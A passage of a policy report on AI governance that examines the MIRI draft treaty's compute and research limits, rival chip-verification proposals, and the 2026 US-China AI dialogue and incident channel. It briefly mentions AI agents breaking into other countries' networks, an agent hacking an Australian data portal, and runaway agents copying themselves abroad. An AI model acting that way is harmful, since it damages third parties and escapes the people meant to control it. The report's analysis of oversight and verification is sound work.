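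Scher and colleagues get two years because they assume the chip uses FP8, a less precise format that doubles its speed. The treaty counts every FP8 operation in full, so two years is the safer figure. The table uses the same assumptions for other numbers of chips.

| H100s | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 73 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 12 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 28 hours | 12 days |
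| 10,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | 17 minutes | 3 hours |

Two years is long enough to put off most people who want to train a new model. The limit on further training is easier to break, because 16 unmonitored chips could exceed it on a downloaded model in 73 days.

Larger hidden clusters are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought 100,000 to a million H100s into China. Even if the total were only 100,000 and inspectors found 99% of them, the remaining 1,000 could together reach the limit in 12 days. The resulting model would still be well behind today's frontier, so one such breach would probably not produce ASI.

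The 120-day deadline also looks optimistic. An appendix to the draft envisages registering clusters of 10,000 chips or more on the first day, clusters of 1,000 by day 10, clusters of 100 by day 100, and clusters of about 16 only in the second year. Each date is roughly when the smallest cluster in that group could reach the limit.

### How a fixed limit weakens

A compute limit restricts what developers can build only as long as their methods stay the same. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, developers could get the same result after three years with 1/27 of the compute (3 × 3 × 3 = 27). If the factor were six, they would need only 1/216.

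The estimate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, and is close to the tenfold fall every two years mentioned in the first section. It is quite uncertain, with a 95% range from a halving every 14 months to one every five months, or a factor of about 1.8 to 5.3 a year.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute after three years for what takes 10^24 FLOP now | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
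| 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 4 months |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 27 days |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP | 3 days |

In the last row, a developer could train the model without telling anyone, because the run would fall below the 10^22 reporting threshold. If the compute needed to train the model fell by a factor of three each year, this would happen after a little more than four years.

Progress can also come in jumps. The same study found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. The agency might have little warning of such a jump.

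The treaty lets the agency's director-general lower the limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, so either the United States or China could let it expire. The agency would test models from approved runs to see how much developers can achieve with a given amount of compute.

Lowering the training limit would not be enough, because the chip limit would also have to fall. If training methods became three times more efficient each year, then after three years the agency would have to cut the chip limit from 16 H100s to about 0.6 of one to ensure that a forbidden run still took two years. That is not much more computing power than a powerful gaming computer has. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. They conclude that the treaty must also slow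 the improvement of training methods.

### Restrictions on research

The treaty would restrict research that could make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict work on training methods that could evade monitoring and on better AI chips. The agency would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under supervision. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

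To check this, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in organisations whose work is hard to distinguish from banned research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier models. They also recommend incentives. AI researchers who lost their jobs because of the treaty might need something like the international centre that, from 1994, helped keep former Soviet weapons scientists employed on peaceful projects.

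Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They defend it here because AI capability depends on both compute and methods, so a treaty that limited only compute would let progress continue through better methods. This argument is hard to dispute if the aim is to stop progress altogether, but it does not show that a ban on research would work. One of their precedents is US control of encryption, which the government treated as a military product until 1996. Gomes cites the same controls as a failure, because people could easily copy the code. A discovery in AI can also fit into a short paper or a few lines of code, so the ban would probably slow the spread of new methods more than prevent it.

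### Inspections and disputes

A member that suspects a hidden site can request a challenge inspection. The accused country must give access within 24 hours and can face up to 20 inspections a year. But the Executive Council must first approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory. The inspected country must also approve the inspectors. The draft is weaker here than the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an accused state has no right to refuse an inspection.

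Other provisions partly make up for this. The two governments would receive all the agency's information and keep using their own intelligence services. Members would have to protect whistleblowers and offer them and their families asylum. Blocking an inspection in either country would also make the other more suspicious.

In a dispute, the accused member must reply within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Council finds a violation, it can require closer monitoring, make the member give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend military or other direct action. These decisions also need consensus, so they would mainly affect countries without a seat on the Council.

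### Protective action and withdrawal

Any member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build ASI, inside or outside the coalition, may take what the treaty calls protective action, including cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. This should be a last resort, normally after sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker must publish its purpose and the conditions under which it will stop, and may not annex territory or use the threat as an excuse to overthrow a government. Other members promise not to treat a measured attack as a provocation, and the Council reviews it afterwards.

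This requires no prior vote, so it avoids the deadlock that has often delayed responses to nuclear violations. It also lets a government attack on mistaken evidence. The Council could judge the attack unjustified, but if the attacker were the United States or China, it could veto that judgment.

The threat of attack might deter a small country, but it is much less believable between the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons and could hardly rely on a promise not to retaliate. As with nuclear sites, the threat could also discourage honest declarations, although Scher and colleagues see an advantage in chips being easier to disable when they are in known facilities.

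A member can leave with 12 months' notice, compared with three for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it leaves, other countries may still take protective action against it. Most countries would therefore have little reason to leave. But the United States or China could refuse to comply, and 100,000 chips could pass the training limit in about three hours. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each of the two countries permanently shut down the other's clusters.

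### Power, membership and lost benefits

Under the draft, a French company that wanted to train a medical model with 10^23 FLOP would need approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector, unless the agency had made an exception for such models. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers, but reply that without a treaty, one to ten people might control a superintelligence with very little public oversight. To limit abuse, they propose narrow powers, transparency and controls shared between countries. The comparison is persuasive for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who agrees with LeCun would think the treaty creates a large new power to guard against an imaginary danger.

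Countries might also prefer to stay out and keep their freedom to develop AI. The treaty discourages this because members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders, but would normally approve chip sales to one another. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all countries to follow if the United States and China lead. That is plausible for countries that import their chips, but it doesn't explain why the two leaders would join. The United States would give up its lead, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. They therefore suggest starting with much smaller steps, such as joint declarations and research on verification.

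The benefits people would lose under the treaty are hard to estimate. They could still use existing models and build specialised ones, but would miss any advances in science or medicine that better general models might have brought. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but fear it would be too short to learn how to make ASI safe. Some researchers hope to shorten the wait by having AI do the safety research. Scher and colleagues consider this a gamble, because an AI good enough to solve the problem might itself be dangerous, while a weaker one might fail.

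The treaty mainly limits training, because in August 2025 existing models did not seem able to contribute much to the creation of ASI. That assumption has since become less safe. If Amodei is right that AI is now speeding up its own development, the models that the treaty leaves running could help researchers find the methods it bans. Scher and colleagues warned that controls would then have to cover the use of models too, which would mean more intrusive inspections.

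### Two less restrictive designs

In June 2025, Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed a "Compute Pause Button" that would also stop training above a compute threshold, but mainly by controlling chips and without banning ideas. In one version, each chip gets a licence for a fixed number of operations and slows down or stops once they are used up. The owner then has to ask a regulator or treaty body for a new licence, and that body could start a pause by refusing. The licences work even without an internet connection.

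The paper cites an estimate that developers could add such licences to existing chips through a software update within about a year. But a well-funded owner might tamper with the software, and a more secure version would take several years to develop. A simple operation counter doesn't show whether a chip is training a model or answering customers' questions, so refusing a licence would also interrupt useful services. Developers might evade a cap on single chips by splitting one large run into many small ones.

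The paper mentions figures common in regulatory proposals, such as 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 operations a second for a cluster. The second figure equals about 100,000 H100s, compared with 16 in the MIRI draft. A threshold that high would not affect most developers, but it would become less effective just as quickly as methods improved. Al Ramiah and colleagues want experts to revise it regularly using broad tests. For example, if a new model matched the previous best score with a quarter of the compute, the experts could cut the threshold to a quarter.

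The April 2026 proposal by Gomes would not limit training at all at first. It has three starting rules for chips with built-in checks:

- Training runs above a set size leave a signed record of the compute and the chips they used.
- The most capable models run only on approved hardware, so that nobody can copy them secretly.
- Chips report regularly that they still follow the rules, and lose some of their abilities if they fail to do so.

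An international body similar to the IAEA would check the records and investigate unusual patterns. After a first violation, it would monitor the violator more closely and require it to fix the problem. If the violation continued, the body would suspend the violator's certification, which would restrict its use of approved infrastructure. Serious or repeated cases would go to a separate enforcement body, and states could respond by imposing export controls or cutting off access to shared computing power.

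| | MIRI draft | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Gomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Banned above 10^24 FLOP | Blocked above a threshold that experts revise | Recorded, with no limit at first |
| Research | Partly banned | No ban | No ban |
| Main response to a breach | Sanctions, then possibly force | Chips stop working, fines, seizure | Correction, suspension, then action by states |

Gomes also gives more attention to abuse of the system. Several parties would have to sign before anyone could restrict a chip remotely, civil society groups would have access to the records, and the rules would expire unless members renewed them. The MIRI draft has no expiry date, although its Executive Council must hold a review conference every three years.

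The gradual response suits honest mistakes and disputes over paperwork, and it is much less likely to start a war. But it would be slow against a determined cheat. 1,000 hidden chips could finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, possibly before the first deadline for correcting the problem.

The two proposals also differ on old chips. Gomes accepts that chips without built-in checks will stay in use for years, because their share of the world's computing power will shrink as new ones replace them. Scher and colleagues object that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share. A shrinking share is good enough if the aim is to know about most large training runs, but the old chips have to be found too if a single secret run could be a catastrophe.

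## The US-China dialogue and incident channel

In September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI and promised to open a communication channel for AI incidents. These steps are far less than the MIRI draft would require, and neither limits what a country may build. Together, though, they are the closest the two leading AI states have come to a standing arrangement on frontier AI.

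### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. The talks produced no joint statement, and no second round followed under President Biden. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not say how either side could check that the other was complying.

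When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. At the time, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, who lead the two countries' trade talks, were put in charge of the dialogue. Their teams met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, and China's commerce ministry counts the exchange on AI there as the dialogue's first session (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*).

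Trump and Xi confirmed the plan at the White House that week, and each government published its own list of results. The American wording appears in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and the Chinese wording in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The next day Trump told reporters that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that Trump gave no details of what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

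Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But no written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports.

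| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | Lists no such agreement |
| Military use, after Shenzhen | Humans must be involved in decisions | AI must stay under human control |

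Trump uses "super intelligence" as his preferred term for AI, not for the superhuman systems that the MIRI draft would ban. The difference in terms does little harm in an announcement, but it could cause trouble in a binding text, where a government that wanted to avoid reporting a break-in by an ordinary AI agent could argue that it was not an "SI incident".

The military understanding is vaguer still. In the same interview, Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" operations. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each attack. If an AI system proposed 200 targets and an officer approved the list in ten minutes, a human would have been involved, but for only three seconds per target. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans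 in charge of military AI*. Inspectors would need to see military software and command procedures, which are among the secrets states guard most closely.

### What the two governments have left open

Only the United States and China belong to the dialogue, and their duties are to exchange views and set up the channel. No published terms give the dialogue access to anything a government does not choose to show, or set out a response to a breach. The September agreement came 28 months after the Geneva talks.

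The governments also haven't published the channel's rules. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use it and what each side would have to tell the other. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an incident could be a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who sits at each end of the channel. Neither government has said what happens if one of them stays silent.

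Bessent has named some possible subjects for the dialogue, including AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Both governments have reason to fear these.

It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place as a separate session or whether the Shenzhen summit replaced it. The trade negotiators who lead the dialogue meet often and have direct access to their presidents, but they may be tempted to trade a safety measure for a tariff cut. They would also need technical staff to interpret incident reports.

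### The hotline of 1963

Some people have compared the AI channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The two governments signed a memorandum on 20 June 1963 to set up a direct link, which began working 71 days later, on 30 August. By early December 2026, about as many days had passed since the September summit, and neither Washington nor Beijing had announced that the AI channel was working.

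The link connected a pair of teleprinters. Written messages reduced the risk that a leader would mishear something or answer too quickly, and gave translators time to get the wording right. The memorandum specified the cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, as well as a backup radio link. Each government had to keep its end running and promptly deliver messages to its leader.

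During the Six-Day War in June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, and the United States sent aircraft towards it, near Soviet warships. President Johnson used the hotline to Moscow to say that the aircraft were only going to investigate. An AI channel could provide similar reassurance if an American company's AI agents got into a Chinese power company's computers. The Straits Times reports that Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, says it is unclear how either government would now assure the other that such a break-in was not a deliberate attack.

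The 1963 memorandum did not define an emergency or require anyone to report one. The two governments added reporting duties in a separate 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents.

| | Hotline, 1963 | Accidents agreement, 1971 | AI channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to use it | In an emergency, which the leaders judge | After certain nuclear incidents and before certain missile launches | For "AI incidents", with no published definition |
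| Who answers | Staff on duty day and night | Mainly the hotline staff | Not published |
| Duty to report | None | Immediate notice of specified incidents | Not published |
| Penalty for silence | None | None | Not published |

Under the 1971 agreement, a state whose weapon was involved in an accident also had to try to make it harmless. An equivalent for AI would require a government to have a runaway agent shut down. That would be hard, because the agent would probably belong to a company and might have copied itself to computers abroad.

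A channel is also of little use if one side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two militaries have since resumed regular talks, and in September 2026 they promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that progress has been slow, partly because officials in Washington disagree.

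### How much would an alert prove?

A state that had launched a deliberate attack could use the channel to pass it off as an accident. An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that Beijing discovers American agents in a power company's network and thinks there is a 30% chance that they got there by accident. Suppose also that Washington would report every accident, but would falsely claim an accident after half of its deliberate attacks. Once a message arrives, the chance that the break-in really was an accident is:

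0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 46%

Beijing would still think an attack slightly more likely than an accident. If Washington also had to supply evidence that it could fake after only one attack in ten, Beijing's estimate of the chance of an accident would rise to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1), or about 81%. Such evidence could include records of the agents' actions, if the two governments had agreed in advance which records developers must keep.

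In this example, silence would prove that the break-in was an attack, because Washington reports every accident. In practice, a government may say nothing because it does not know an accident has happened. California's SB 53, for example, generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A channel between governments would need much faster reporting from companies, or the other side might discover the incident first.

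### Why neither part verifies a limit

Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This would be research cooperation, much like the joint tests by the network of AI safety institutes. Each country would learn something about testing, but not what the other was training.

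The incident channel would be a confidence-building measure, an arrangement that makes states less likely to misread each other. States would use it to report things that have already gone wrong. It might not reveal a breach of a limit on AI development, because a country could secretly train a model in its own data centres without causing an incident.

There is also no limit to verify yet. To add one, the two governments would need at least four things:

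1. A commitment that both define in the same way.
2. Declarations of their advanced chips and large training runs.
3. Inspectors or instruments that both sides trust, with access to data centres in both countries.
4. A procedure for disputed findings and an agreed response to a breach.

The governments' own texts are still a long way from the checkable claims that the Safe AI Forum's paper discusses.

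An easier first step would be a duty to report any AI agent that accidentally enters the other country's networks. The victim could partly check compliance without inspectors, because the agent would leave traces on the victim's computers. If Chinese investigators traced a break-in to an American company and had received no alert, they would know that the reporting had failed. But they could not easily tell whether the US government had hidden the incident or never heard of it, and an intruder might have disguised the attack's origin. The duty would also have to exclude deliberate spying, which neither government would report. Even so, it would give both sides some practice in making a specific promise about AI and checking whether the other had kept it.

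### Chips, copying and the race

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Chinese companies that cannot buy the best American chips have been able to rent time on them in data centres abroad, and the new rules also cover this. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Nvidia's H200 remains the most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy with a licence, but Bessent said they had ordered few because China was trying to build its own supply.

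In September, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs quoted Xi as saying that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other" (*President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump*, 2026). Chip controls guard against China, and while they remain, Beijing may see any proposed limit on compute as another attempt to keep it behind. Washington worries about losing its lead. Bessent called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using.

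The controls could also make later verification harder. A foreign data centre that rents out chips has records of who used them and for how long, but outsiders know much less about work that Chinese companies do on Chinese chips at home. On the other hand, the controls let Washington offer more chip sales in return for inspections, as in Belfield's proposal. Trump seems to be moving away from such a deal, since he said after Shenzhen that he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none.

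Accusations of copying add to the mistrust. Before the May summit, the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology. A developer can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights by training its own model on the other model's answers, a method called distillation. American companies therefore have a reason to refuse Chinese testers extended access to their models. The two countries can avoid most of this problem by exchanging test methods, which each can apply to its own models.

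Neither government has offered to slow down. Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). China has called for restrictions on AI, but its state media rejected Amodei's plan for pacing. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested in May that the governments discuss chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere. That may help the talks survive, but talks on verified limits could not avoid the subject, because inspectors would have to start by counting chips.

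### Two countries or many?

The practical case for starting with two countries is strong. The United States and China hold most of the world's AI computing power, and they could act without waiting for some 190 other governments. A bilateral deal is also the only kind that Trump has welcomed. At the Shenzhen summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and a day later he announced guardrails with Xi. These positions are compatible if he objects mainly to global institutions.

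Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks. But Chan considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". If he is right, the choice for now is between modest talks and no talks. *Before the first AI crisis*, a blog post by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) at the Institute for Security and Technology, argues for developing "a habit of talking" before anything goes badly wrong.

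The channel's obvious drawback is that it leaves out every other country. OpenAI's agents hacked an Australian government data portal, but Australia has no place in the channel. A warning between the US and China would not reach Australia unless one of them passed it on. The states that signed the Finnish-Norwegian call want an institution that could also convene other governments. Without one, the two leading countries might agree on tests and incident definitions that suit their own companies and expect other countries to adopt them.

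A bilateral channel can later expand to other states. France and Britain set up their own links with Moscow in 1966 and 1967. The United States and China could publish their definition of an incident and let other states use the same form for their reports. This would carry little risk, since the form itself would contain no secrets.

China officially wants something broader too. When asked on 28 September whether the dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

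China has also proposed its own organisation. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang called in Shanghai for a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably be based there. It would mainly help countries cooperate on AI development and rules, and give developing countries more access to the technology. That would make it closer to a research-sharing body than to an inspectorate. Xi Jinping promoted the idea again at a summit in South Korea that autumn.

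The organisation's current status is uncertain. The reporter who questioned Guo assumed that China had recently founded it, but Guo, as quoted by Sputnik's Chinese service, neither confirmed this nor mentioned the organisation. The reporter also suggested that the new channel reflected American thinking more than Chinese, because it was limited to safety and warnings between particular states. China may see no conflict between the channel and the organisation, since it can discuss dangers with Washington while offering other countries help with development. But an organisation that China founded and hosted would struggle to attract the United States, which already opposes a UN role in governing AI.

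Britain is trying a third route through the G20, a group of large economies that includes both rivals. Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, when Britain takes over the presidency. Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to agree on an AI "pact" with common standards at the following summit, in Manchester in November 2027. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* cites a source familiar with the British discussions who compared the approach to a "coalition of the willing". Burnham would still need American and Chinese approval, and was expected to begin with private talks instead of presenting a plan in Miami.
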